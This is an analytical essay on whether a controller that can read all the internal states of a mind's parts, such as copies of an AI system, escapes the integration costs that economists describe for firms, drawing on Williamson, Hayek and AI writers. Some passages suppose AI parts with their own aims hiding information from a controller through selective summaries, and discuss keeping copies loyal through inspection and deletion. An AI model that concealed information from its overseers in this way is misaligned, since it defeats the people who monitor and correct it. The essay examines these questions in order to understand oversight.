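# Does full read access to a mind's internals remove the costs of integrating its parts?

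## What are integration costs, and what would full read access to a mind change?

Integration costs are the losses that arise when separate units come under one controller instead of dealing with each other independently. Economists study these losses in firms. A company that buys its supplier gains control over the supplier's work but usually loses something too, and such losses help explain why no single company runs the whole economy. The question of integration costs also applies to minds, insofar as a mind consists of components that hold different information and something that directs them. Economists attribute some of these losses in firms to what the head office cannot see. A mind that can inspect all its own components, either by introspection (reading its own internal states) or with tools, seems to avoid this problem.

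### Why firms exist, and why there is more than one

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why people set up organisations when prices could in principle direct all production. Economists of the time described an economy coordinated by prices, in which workers move to better-paid uses of their labour until the difference in pay disappears. Inside a firm, however, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it.

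He answered that using prices costs something. A buyer has to find out what the relevant prices are and then negotiate a contract for each exchange. Longer contracts save some of that work, but the further ahead a contract runs, the less the buyer knows what to ask for. Employment avoids both difficulties. The worker agrees, for a wage, to follow an employer's directions within certain limits, and the employer settles the details later.

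If organising production inside a firm saves money, something must stop one big firm from doing all of it. Coase thought that as a firm grows, the cost of organising one more transaction rises and the person in charge increasingly fails to put resources where they are worth most. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction inside costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. He expected these costs to rise faster when transactions are far apart, differ in kind, or involve prices that are likely to change. These conditions give a manager more to keep track of, so the explanation rests largely on how much one person can handle. It is also hard to apply because, as Crémer remarks in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (2010), Coase offered very little guidance on how to evaluate either side of the balance.

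### The selective intervention puzzle

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, found such explanations incomplete because they assume that the head of a larger firm has to manage more. Suppose the owner of a factory buys the firm that supplies its components and tells the managers of both units to carry on as before, with the same prices, the same orders, and each unit keeping its own profits. So far the merged firm does exactly as well as the two separate ones did. The owner then intervenes only where a joint decision would bring a net gain. Williamson calls this selective intervention.

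Let V be what the two units earn as independents, and let g be the net gain from stepping in on a given occasion, which may be negative. An owner who steps in only when g is above zero earns V plus the average of max(g, 0), so the merged firm always earns at least V, and sometimes more. By the same reasoning, the firm should buy the next supplier, and the one after that, until a single firm owns everything. Real firms stop far short of this, so a step in the argument must be wrong.

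The argument is a problem for any theory that attributes the limits of firms to ignorance at the top. Williamson himself had proposed such a theory in 1967. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a bigger firm needs more ranks, and messages become more distorted as they pass up and down through them. He drew on experiments by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, including one in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl in turn, each copying the previous drawing, and the last version was recognisably a cat. But messages need to reach the top only if the decisions are made there. An owner who knows very little can leave the units alone and still collect V, so ignorance on its own reduces the gains from a merger but doesn't turn them into losses.

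The solution Williamson settled on concerns four promises that the two sides would have to keep, which he lists in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009). The buyer promises that the supplier's managers will go on collecting their unit's net receipts. The managers promise to take due care of equipment that now belongs to the buyer. The buyer also promises to use its authority only where it expects a net gain, and to report and divide those gains honestly.

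None of these promises is self-enforcing. The buyer now controls the accounts and can shift profit by changing depreciation charges or the prices one unit charges the other. The supplier's managers can raise this year's receipts by running the machines hard and putting off maintenance, which the buyer discovers late and has trouble proving. Once both sides foresee this, the merged firm relies on salaries and supervision instead, and the managers lose much of their reason to work hard.

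One of Williamson's examples is Tenneco, an American conglomerate with almost 100,000 employees. Late in 1980 it bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200. Tenneco wanted to keep Houston's oil explorers, so it offered them special pay and agreed to run the company as an independent subsidiary. Bureaucracy then long delayed the pay package, and a Tenneco vice president explained that the company had to pay everyone by the same standard. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its management, 25% of its explorers and 19% of its production people, and Tenneco could no longer maintain it as a distinct unit. Williamson calls his examples merely suggestive, which seems right, since an acquisition can go wrong for many reasons.

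Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, objects that most of these difficulties show only that integration is costly, and have little bearing on intervention. Neglected machines lower V whether or not the owner steps in. The owner's promises about accounts, rewards and promotions bear on intervention more directly, because an owner who steps in may break them. So the argument can fail either because the merger damages the units even if the owner leaves them alone, or because the owner can't stay out when staying out is best. Crémer finds that in all the solutions economists have proposed, the owner can still act after making the deal.

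### Four sources of integration cost

Economists still disagree about which limit on firms matters most. In *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, Klein (2010) contrasts Kenneth Arrow's emphasis on the structure of information inside firms with Williamson's emphasis on commitment. Klein prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument about economic calculation, which holds that planners without market prices cannot work out what resources are worth. Sorting the costs by cause helps when comparing firms with minds.

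Conflicting aims are the most familiar source of integration costs. The manager of the acquired supplier wants high receipts this year, while the owner wants machines that last.

Another is asymmetric information, where one party knows something relevant that another does not and may gain by concealing it. For example, people who apply for health insurance know more about their own condition than the insurer does, and those in poor health have reason to keep quiet about it. Economists call this adverse selection. The hidden information can also be about an action. A policyholder may take less care once insured, which economists call moral hazard, and the supplier's manager who skips maintenance is a similar case.

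Costs also come from limits on processing capacity, the amount of information a controller can turn into decisions in a given time. Williamson uses Herbert Simon's term "bounded rationality" for conduct that is "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". A controller with bounded rationality cannot work through every contingency in advance, and it has more to process if, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place.

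The remaining source is lack of commitment, the inability to bind one's later conduct. Williamson repeats a story from the economist Branko Horvat about a loss-making computer centre in a socialist enterprise. The enterprise's council promised the centre's members a share of any improvement on previous years. An exceptionally capable new manager then produced very large improvements. The council went back on its promise, distributed the surplus as it saw fit, and explained that nobody had known the centre could do so well. The centre went back to making losses. The council already knew the results when it broke its promise, so better information about them would not have helped.

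These sources matter in combination, and Williamson's theory requires both bounded rationality and opportunism, by which he means self-interest pursued with guile. If the parties could reason without limit, they could write a contract at the outset that covered every contingency. An incomplete contract would be enough if they weren't opportunistic, because each would keep a promise to disclose everything relevant and act for the joint profit. Williamson adds that the parties must have made investments worth little outside the relationship, since otherwise either could find another partner.

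Some difficulties remain even when aims are shared. The economics of teams, developed by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, assumes members who all want the same thing but have limited capacity. Such a team still has to work out who should know what and who should decide. Williamson calls this problem interesting but considerably simpler than his own. It may be the main problem for a mind whose parts share the same aims.

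### From firms to minds

A part of a mind is a component, such as a module, subagent or copy, that holds information and influences what the whole mind does. The controller directs the parts and may overrule them. It can be inside the mind or oversee it from outside. What counts as a part or the controller depends on the mind.

In a person, the parts are brain systems. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models the brain as two systems, one of which lacks information that the other has. The two may also differ in how far ahead they look. Under these two conflicts, the uninformed system links consumption to labour in every period, much as a head office that cannot check its divisions' claims might tie their budgets to output. In *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011), a coordinator divides limited resources among brain systems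 that have private information about their own needs. Both models draw on evidence from neuroscience, but the coordinator and the conflicts are modelling assumptions rather than discoveries about the brain.

An artificial neural network passes numbers, called activations, through layers of simple units. Training sets the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. The network's parts are groups of units that together do some recognisable job, and whoever studies the network partly decides where one group ends and the next begins. The network may have no internal controller, in which case the controller is a person or program outside it that reads its activations and can alter or stop what it does.

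A group of AI copies looks more like a firm. Each copy runs the same network but works from its own context, the text and data it is currently processing, and a coordinating copy or program assigns tasks and can cancel them. The online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that a unified intelligence able to observe all its subsystems directly would not need prices or contracts. Several readers replied that copies with different contexts hold different information, and some doubted that merging those contexts would be easy. Copies that hold different information are separate parts even if their weights are identical.

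Williamson's puzzle applies here with little change. If a controller oversees fifty copies that previously worked independently, and intervenes only where doing so yields a net gain, then by the earlier arithmetic the integrated group should never do worse than the fifty did on their own. If it does worse, the loss is an integration cost.

The analogy is loose, because Houston's explorers had aims of their own, were paid by Tenneco, and could leave for a competitor. None of this is true of a group of units that detects edges in an image, so the loss of effort that Williamson relies on has no obvious counterpart there. He touches on this case when he remarks that robots obey without social conditioning, though only within a limited range of responses.

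Other parts may have something like aims. The essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that will never trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom pizza, or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function, meaning a single numerical ranking of the toppings, captures this behaviour. A committee of two does, if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and either can veto a change. The essay extends the construction to any consistent preferences and suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee. This result concerns how behaviour can be represented, so a mind that acts like a committee need not contain members that a controller could locate and inspect.

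### What read access would change

Read access is the ability to inspect any internal state of a part at will, without relying on what the part reports. Firms have only audits, and economists disagree about how much a merger improves even those. Williamson cites Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who assume that an owner can audit a separate company just as well as a subsidiary. He disagrees because employees whose fates depend on the same firm have reason to cooperate with its auditors, and sometimes even hint at where the trouble lies. Either way, the auditor depends on records and on what people choose to disclose, while a controller with read access can inspect the part's internal states directly.

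Of the four sources of cost, read access appears to remove only asymmetric information. The controller can look up a fact that a part holds instead of asking for it, and can observe careless work as it happens instead of inferring it from a later breakdown. The parts' aims may still conflict, but a part could no longer serve its own aims by hiding what it knows or does.

Full read access does not solve the problem of commitment. Three of the four promises in Williamson's list are made by the buyer, which here corresponds to the controller. Being able to see into its parts does not let them see into the controller or make the controller better at leaving them alone, and it might make it worse at that. *More on Selective Intervention* recounts how the hearing-aid maker Oticon struggled to sustain a very flat, decentralised organisation, and raises the possibility that informational distance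 between ranks protects the lower ones by making it harder for top managers to intervene.

Read access also adds no processing capacity. Williamson quotes Simon on chess, where both players see the whole board and know all the rules, but are still uncertain what to do because they cannot compute everything that follows from the position. A controller may likewise be able to inspect every state of every part, but be unable to turn those states into good decisions in time. The question about minds can therefore be stated precisely. Suppose a controller with finite processing capacity can inspect any internal state of any part at will. How much of the cost of integration does it avoid compared with a controller that must rely on reports, and how much of that saving is offset by the work of finding, combining and acting on what it can read?

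## Why expect a mind that can see all its parts to escape these costs?

On the optimistic view, a controller that can read all its parts avoids almost all the costs of integration, and the work of handling what it reads offsets very little of that benefit. Several writers on AI have argued for this view or something close to it. They appeal to two advantages that a mind might have over a firm, often without distinguishing them. The parts of a mind may all have the same goal, and the controller may be able to read them.

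### The argument from read access

None of these writers sets the argument out in steps, but its strongest version runs as follows.

1. The controller can read any internal state of any part.
2. Whatever the controller can read, it knows.
3. Whatever the controller knows, it can use in time for the decisions that the knowledge bears on.
4. A controller that can use everything its parts know does at least as well as the parts would do independently.
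5. Therefore, bringing the parts under one controller costs nothing, and it brings a gain wherever the parts do better by acting together.

To see why the fourth premise holds, suppose two copies of an AI system would each run the same compute-intensive calculation because neither has information about the other. A controller with information about what both are doing can order one calculation and pass the result to both. On every other matter, it can order exactly what the copies would have done anyway. The controller's possible plans therefore include what the copies would have done independently, so the best of those plans is never worse than leaving the copies uncoordinated.

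This improves on Williamson's puzzle about selective intervention. His owner could be sure of V, the units' independent earnings, only by leaving the units alone, whereas a controller with all their information could be sure of V while making every decision itself. The premise assumes that the controller never overrules its parts for bad reasons, so it could still fail if the controller cannot commit to that.

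### Parts that want the same thing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) depends on the loyalty of an AI system's parts and does not require anyone to read them. He writes that bureaucracy and agency problems counteract economies of scale in human organisations. Agency problems arise when workers' goals differ from those of the people they work for. An AI system's modules need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole, so the system could avoid a sizeable share of these inefficiencies. Bostrom adds that "perfectly loyal parts" would make secrets easier to keep, because a competitor would find no disgruntled employees to bribe.

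Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied similar reasoning to companies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Many industries have large economies of scale, for instance because companies can spread fixed costs over more output. But the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people, which limits how large companies grow. Dai argues that if every worker were an AGI trying to do what the chief executive wants, almost all of these internal costs would disappear, including the costs of monitoring and auditing. Dai even suggests that, if only output mattered, it might be best for copies of one AGI to control everything. By "almost all", Dai means all the coordination costs caused by differences in values, so the claim holds only if the other costs are small.

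Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already described a way to obtain workers this loyal using emulations, which are programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do its work. An operator saves an emulation's state and makes copies, which all start with the same motives. The operator establishes what those motives are through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. The copies might develop different values as their experiences diverge, so each agrees to be deleted after a short time, and a fresh copy of the saved state replaces it.

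Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and expects its members to cooperate where no law could make them. Anyone who sold improved emulations would need patents or copyrights to stop customers from copying them without limit, but the members of a superorganism could refrain from making too many copies of themselves.

Deleting a copy also throws away what it learned on the job. Shulman proposes saving a new state once a copy has picked up the information a task requires. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Shulman On Superorgs*, thinks the loss would remain serious. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind that keeps all the adaptations, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Hanson also expects values to drift apart in large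 systems whose parts adapt to different local circumstances, and thinks that detecting and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. If he is right, an organisation must choose between losing much of what its copies learn separately and spending resources to keep specialised copies loyal.

### A centre that takes everything in

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, also expects loyal workers, but emphasises how much information the centre can absorb. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees and learns about the company from filtered reports and dashboards. Patel imagines an AI version of Pichai whose bandwidth is limited only by the number of chips it runs on. Copies of this AI replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers and review every change to the company's code. A central "mega-Sundar" then absorbs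 what the copies have learned through summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or edits to its weights.

Patel gives this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right, with some qualifications. A company's internal planning may drift from market realities, so it still needs an outside test such as profit and loss. Shareholders would know as little as they do now while the AI managers knew everything, which would make the agency problem between them worse.

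The essay also treats central processing capacity as something a company has to buy. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computation for mega-Sundar. Even if that money is well spent, the cost of integration grows with the size of the company if the centre needs more chips for every unit it absorbs.

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further and traces each economic institution to a human limitation. Prices exist because information about preferences and production is scattered and hidden. Contracts exist because nobody can verify a commitment directly, and property rights exist because some goods can't serve two users at once. The essay concludes that such institutions become "vestigial" without those limitations.

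Seeing every part removes only some of those limitations. Two parts of a mind that both need all of the same chip can't use it at once, however clearly the controller sees them. Something must decide which job runs first, which requires comparing the jobs' value. The essay assumes that the controller finds the best allocation but doesn't explain how it would calculate one.

### What each advantage buys without the other

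A controller that cannot read its copies can still believe them when they say a job is finished, provided they share its aims. It doesn't need to audit them, and they volunteer whatever they expect to matter. Each copy also sifts its own experience and passes on a short account, which saves the controller a good deal of processing. Honest mistakes can still mislead the controller, since a copy can't report what it has overlooked or can't put into words. The controller also has to judge from the copies' behaviour whether they still share its aims.

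Read access works differently when aims are not shared, as Dai's example of asymmetric information helps to show. A monopolist would like to charge each buyer slightly less than the product is worth to that buyer, but buyers have a reason to understate that value. Suppose the product costs $2 to make and is worth $10 to one buyer and $4 to another. If the monopolist has to set a single price, a price just under $10 would sell one unit for a profit of about $8, while a price just under $4 would sell two units for a total profit of about $4. The monopolist chooses the high price, so the second buyer goes without, even though selling to that buyer would have created $2 of value. If the monopolist could read the buyers' valuations, it would charge each a separate price and make both sales. The buyers would still want to pay as little as possible, but they could no longer hide how much they were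 willing to pay.

This monopolist needs one number from each buyer and knows which number to look for. A controller reading parts that have their own aims often won't know where to look, and the parts have no reason to tell it. It has to pick out the relevant information itself, which parts that shared its aims would have done, and then impose its decisions on parts that would prefer something else. Read access alone therefore adds to the work of a controller with limited processing capacity, and shared aims reduce that work.

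Shulman's scheme combines the two advantages. The operator inspects the emulation closely before copying it and can then rely mostly on the copies' loyalty. This takes less work than reading every copy continuously, but it works only while the copies stay close to the state that the operator inspected.

### Dai and Shah on the costs that remain

In June 2019, while drafting a newsletter summary of Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised the problem that units that agree can still face costs. He found the post's argument compelling for human-level AI systems that try to do what their overseers want. But he noted in his draft that removing agency problems would not remove those caused by "information asymmetry".

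Dai replied that economists use this term for a problem caused by differing values, as in the monopolist's case. Copies of a single AGI have the same or nearly the same values, so they can ask each other and expect an honest answer. Dai then wondered whether Shah meant the technical cost of spreading information among copies that hold different pieces of it. That cost seemed much smaller to Dai.

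Shah confirmed that this was what he meant, and added that parts may also differ in what they are good at. He wasn't sure that agency problems were the bigger burden. In his experience of large companies, his own goals had not conflicted with the company's, but whatever plan the company had was too large and complex for him to understand easily. He suggested that even agents who all want the same thing might work most efficiently without each knowing the full plan, because communicating it would take so much effort.

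Dai proposed calling these "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences" and argued that they would not stop one AGI from running everything efficiently. A company whose workers and managers were fully aligned could adopt what Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division operates like a separate company and a chief executive looks for the rare cases where coordinating them would help. This is selective intervention. Williamson expected distrust to defeat it, but shared aims would remove most of that distrust.

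Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms and would succeed or fail together, so the company would lose the information that comes from seeing which firms succeed and which fail. He guessed that this effect was small. Dai answered that each division could keep its own profit and loss accounts and the company could close divisions that lost money, though it might be tricky to judge how much a loss-making division benefits the rest. Shah accepted the point. He had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its field, so the company would have nothing to replace it with, but he wasn't sure that this would happen.

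Dai had also pointed to Hanson's list of inefficiencies in firms, most or all of which seemed to come from differences in values. Shah then said he was more convinced that agency problems are significantly larger than the other problems. He conceded only a point about relative size, and the evidence comes from human companies, where conflicts of interest are everywhere. It doesn't show how large the other costs would become in an organisation that had no such conflicts and so kept growing.

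Dai's answer about divisions is the stronger one because it works even if moving information is very expensive. As in Williamson's puzzle, the chief executive can leave the divisions alone. But such a company avoids the cost of central knowledge by doing without most of it. Any advantage it has over separate firms comes from the chief executive noticing chances to coordinate, which requires some knowledge of several divisions at once.

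Dai remained somewhat uncertain too, because Hanson's reply to Shulman said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Hanson had said that many other factors influence coordination, but Dai could not find a list of them and got no answer when he asked Hanson. *Shulman On Superorgs* does contain one candidate, which is that copies adapted to different tasks could be hard to merge even if they all wanted the same thing.

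Dai and Shah agreed that the argument applies to some AI systems better than others. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI may consist of many separate services, each optimised for one task. Dai and Shah thought agency problems would probably persist between such services. Dai saw this as a reason to expect competition to favour a single AGI over a collection of services. It also means we can't assume that the parts of a mind share aims if they were trained for different purposes.

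### When the context window fills up

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* claims that copies of an AI system can merge and share what they know far more easily than people can. One commenter replied that a copy can paste its context into another copy's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, but that this window eventually fills up. Copies could instead store what they learn in their weights. The commenter doubted that this would work on a global scale, because a network that keeps learning may lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

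The essayist answered that a copy can share a summary instead of its whole context. Some information, such as a random password, can't be summarized, but most can be compressed heavily. The context specific to a job is probably small, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning general professional skills that the AI would already have. Later systems might exchange activations or weights directly instead of text.

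The commenter mostly agreed but expected the number of important new contexts to grow at least as fast as a model's capacity to learn them. The essayist asked why, granting that the number of possible contexts is enormous but doubting that the jobs in a real economy involve so many. Neither offered measurements. Another reader warned that what one copy has learned may depend on everything else in its context, so a skill taken from one copy might not work properly in another.

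The reply about summaries is a reasonable description of how a group of AI copies might work, but it weakens the claim that the controller observes everything. A controller that relies on summaries learns only what the parts chose to include. Each part has to judge what is relevant without knowing what the others know, and a part with its own aims could use the summary to hide things. For instance, one copy may leave out a minor change to a file format because the change doesn't affect its own task, even though another copy's work depends on that format. The controller could use its read access to find the change in the first copy's full context, but only if it had some reason to look there.

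The controller in this example can read the fact but doesn't know it. If it read every context in full, it might not learn of the change until the second copy had finished its work. The optimistic case therefore depends mainly on its second and third premises, which are that a controller knows whatever it can read and that it can use whatever it knows in time for the decision.

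## Does Hayek's argument about local knowledge apply inside a single mind?

Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reasons to doubt that a central authority can know and use everything its members know. He was replying to economists who thought a planning board could direct production efficiently. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he accepts that a planner with all the relevant information, a fixed set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means would face only a problem of logic. But he argues that no planner could be in that position, because the information exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in separate people's minds. A controller with read access to all of a mind's parts seems to be in the position Hayek thought impossible.

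### Hayek's argument

Hayek distinguishes scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might assemble, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". This local knowledge includes knowing that a certain machine is idle, or that a warehouse holds surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships without a fixed route. Such facts are valuable only briefly, since a shipper can use an empty hold only until the ship sails.

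In Hayek's view, economic problems arise only from change. If a plan could run for years without adjustment, a central board would have a much easier task. But a factory keeps its costs down through daily decisions that depend on circumstances nobody knew the day before. A board would learn of these circumstances through statistics, which have to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details. A particular decision may depend on those details, so Hayek concludes that it must be left to the "man on the spot", who knows them.

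That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and can learn it from prices. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of tin disappears. The price rises, and users of tin economise without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what started it. Hayek compares producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

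In this argument, central control faces two obstacles: people cannot send their local knowledge to the centre, and the centre could not process it soon enough if they did. Hayek later put more weight on a third obstacle, that some of the knowledge does not exist until someone acts. Read access helps much more with the first obstacle than with the other two.

### Sending local knowledge to the centre

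People often cannot pass on what they know because they cannot put it into words. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) remarks that a person's useful skills are not mainly ones they could recite in detail or report to a government agency. Knowledge that people cannot put into words is usually called tacit knowledge. An experienced baker, for example, may be able to tell when dough is ready without being able to explain how.

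Inside a mind, this obstacle largely disappears. A part's skill has a physical form, such as the weights of a neural network, and a controller with read access can copy the weights without needing a description of the skill. The copy will work even if nobody understands how it works. (Whether the controller then knows what the part knows is another matter, and in *The Sensory Order* Hayek argued that no mind can fully explain its own workings.)

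In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is already weakening this obstacle in companies. In their model, local managers hold knowledge that makes the equipment around them productive. If they cannot hand that knowledge over, the company does better when they own the equipment too, because ownership gives them more reason to invest in their work. If AI can extract the knowledge, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the equipment, and may gain more by coordinating the units. In an early example from the 1980s, the headquarters of the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to decide when each store should mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples.

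In *Information and Economics*, Cockshott and Cottrell (1997) defend economic planning against Hayek's essay point by point, and they consider even his example of the shipper dated. Airlines centralised this sort of knowledge decades ago with booking systems such as American Airlines' SABRE, and a local travel agent can find flights between almost any two cities in the world.

These systems hold only what someone has arranged to record, whereas a controller with read access can inspect anything that has left a trace in a part's state. But if the controller copies a part at noon, the copy will lack whatever the original learns at one o'clock. Copying therefore works well for lasting skills, but the controller has to keep rereading the original for the passing facts that Hayek cared about most.

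### Processing it in time

Even if the controller can read every part's current state instantly, it still has to work out what to do. Hayek doubted that a central board could take in all the relevant knowledge, integrate it and issue orders while the knowledge was still useful. The difficulty is aggregation delay, the time needed to combine many pieces of information into one decision. The information goes out of date in the meantime.

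If one of fifty copies of an AI system notices that a processor will be free for two seconds, a controller could find the best use for it by comparing what all fifty are doing. But if the comparison takes three seconds, the processor will no longer be free. The copy that noticed could have used it at once, though perhaps for something less valuable. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off between speed and completeness.

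Cockshott and Cottrell reply that central calculation can be faster than a market. A market tries out one state of the economy at a time, and they argue that prices change only as fast as producers can move goods or bring new factories into use. Computers can search through many possible states without changing the real economy. They also work faster when they are close together, because signals travel a shorter distance. This is a good answer to the problem of communication delays for a mind that runs in one building, but it leaves open how long the search would take.

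Cockshott and Cottrell also accept that some local knowledge is too specific to be worth centralising, such as which worker in a plant is fastest and which is most reliable. They think the plant can use this knowledge itself while meeting a target set by the centre, as the plants of large companies already do. This is a fair defence of planning, but for these decisions they accept Hayek's conclusion that the people on the spot should decide. A controller that followed the same advice would leave much of what it could read unused.

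Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat limited processing capacity and knowledge that managers cannot hand over as separate obstacles. In their model, if headquarters can process only ten of its fifty units, the multiplier that coordination applies to the return on investment must be five times as large to guarantee that central ownership is better. They expect AI to raise this capacity a great deal, but point out that machines also create more situations for other machines to take into account. If faster chips speed up the controller and its parts equally, the parts will also produce more for the controller to read each second.

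Some delay is physical. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Mars rovers, which have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to reach them.

A controller that cannot keep up will rely on summaries. Hayek's complaint about statistics then applies to it too, because a summary can leave out a detail that another part needs, like the changed file format in the earlier example.

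### Knowledge that does not exist yet

In the 1968 lecture, Hayek observes that nobody would hold a sporting contest or an examination if they knew the result beforehand. He thinks the same of economic competition, which he describes as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) separates two claims that defenders of markets make, one about using knowledge already dispersed among people and one about creating new knowledge through innovation.

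Read access does little to help a controller get knowledge that does not exist yet. Suppose one part could devise a faster way of sorting data if it were given the problem. Until it works on the problem, its internal states contain no method for the controller to read. The controller might find signs of the ability, but it would have to set the part to work to get the method. Hayek makes a similar point about people. He says their knowledge consists largely of an ability to notice certain conditions, and that they can use this ability effectively only when they can see from prices what others want and how urgently.

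Cockshott and Cottrell point out that many people cannot draw up a complete plan for their Christmas shopping. These people go to the shops, look at the goods and the prices, and find out what they want by choosing. Cockshott and Cottrell use this example to argue that consumers have no fixed preferences that a planner would need to collect. But it also suggests that a planner who could read every shopper's mind before the shopping began would not find a complete list of what they would buy.

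A unified mind can still make discoveries, because its controller can order experiments. It can run ten copies of a part on ten versions of a problem and keep whatever works. Integration hinders discovery if the controller approves only the experiments it expects to succeed. Independent firms try things that a planner would have rejected, and some of those things work. Hayek warns that discovery fails when a majority can stop a few people from trying new methods. A controller could avoid this by giving each part a budget for experiments and not reviewing how the part uses it, but it would then have to let experiments run even when it could see that they looked foolish.

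Hayek admits that nobody can test how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because the tester would have to know the facts already. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not, and he thinks history clearly favours competition. This comparison is a weak guide to minds, because planned economies also suffered from officials who misreported output and workers who had little reason to work hard. A mind with loyal, readable parts might have neither problem.

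### Why a single mind would still use something like prices

The most important passage for minds is in section V of the 1945 essay, where Hayek imagines a single mind that controls a small, self-contained economy and has all the data about it. Even this mind, he says, would not work through every relation between ends and means each time it made a small adjustment. It would attach a number to each scarce resource, reflecting how much it matters to the whole plan, and then compare only the numbers. Using these numbers, which he calls "rates of equivalence", the mind could rearrange its plans "without having to solve the whole puzzle *ab initio*", or from the beginning.

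Suppose a controller divides 100 hours of chip time a day between two parts, A and B. If A already has *x* hours, a little more time is worth 12 − 0.1*x* per hour to the mind as a whole. If B has *y* hours, extra time there is worth 8 − 0.1*y* per hour. The best division gives A 70 hours and B 30, because extra time is then worth 5 per hour to either part and shifting time between them gains nothing. The rate of equivalence for chip time is therefore 5. If a third part proposes a one-hour job worth 7, the controller can decide to accept it by comparing 7 with 5, without looking at what A and B are doing.

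The number is less reliable for large changes, and Hayek limits his claim to small ones. Suppose the third part proposes a job that takes 40 hours and is worth 220. At 5 per hour, the time seems to be worth 200, so the job looks worthwhile. But if A and B each give up 20 hours, the value of an extra hour to each rises steadily from 5 to 7, and together they lose 240. The controller would have to look at A and B again to notice the mistake.

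The controller in this example has all the data but still relies on a summary, because working out what the data imply takes effort. Hayek's argument is therefore about computation as well as secrecy, and read access removes only the secrecy. Cockshott and Cottrell note that Hayek's modern supporters tend to play down the computational side, although Hayek once cited earlier economists who thought it practically impossible to solve the equations for a whole economy.

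The passage challenges the idea that a controller would decide by using everything it could read. It doesn't show that parts should be independent, because a single controller could calculate the rates and make every decision with them.

Cockshott and Cottrell also object to the tin example itself. To decide how to respond to a higher price, a user of tin needs to know whether it will last, which depends on why the price rose. The rise is temporary if miners are on strike, but not if the accessible reserves have run out. This is a good objection, and it shows an advantage of read access. When the rate for chip time jumps from 5 to 7, the controller can look up the cause before it orders a part to rewrite its programs to use less. It can make most decisions from a few numbers and read in detail only where a number has changed unexpectedly.

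### Lange's computer and the role of private ends

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who had defended socialism against Hayek in the 1930s, thought that computers had settled the dispute. He had originally proposed that planners find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In a 1967 essay, he wrote that planners could now solve the equations on an electronic computer in less than a second. He regarded the market as a pre-electronic computing device that was slow and prone to booms and slumps. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, or require one that was too expensive, and that planners would then have to fall back on the market.

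Lange's case is stronger for minds than for the national economies he wrote about. His computer needs figures for its equations, and Hayek's main objection was that nobody could collect them. Read access provides every figure that some part of the mind already holds. It can't provide figures about methods that no part has tried, and if the mind is working on many different problems, the equations may change before the computer has solved them.

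The computer would also output prices. Lange wanted planners to calculate "shadow prices" for future years, because today's market prices reflect only today's conditions. A shadow price serves the same purpose as one of Hayek's rates of equivalence, so the two men disagreed more about whether a planner could obtain such numbers without a market than about whether a planner needs them.

A more radical objection is that prices matter only because people have private ends. Hayek's 1968 lecture lends this some support by distinguishing an economy in the strict sense, in which an organisation serves a single ranking of ends, from a market, in which people pursue many different ends that nobody knows in full. Private ends give the parts of a mind a reason to exaggerate how much they need, and making them pay for what they use is one way to discourage that. If all the parts share one ranking of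 ends, they have nothing to bargain over, and the mind can do without ownership and payment. But it would still need numbers for what its resources are worth in different uses. Even if A and B in the chip-time example wanted exactly the same thing, the controller would have to know what an hour was worth elsewhere before giving it to a third part.

### The Hayek machine

The computer scientist Eric Baum tried to build a problem-solving system that runs on internal prices. He named it the Hayek machine in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999). *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives the fullest account of a later version.

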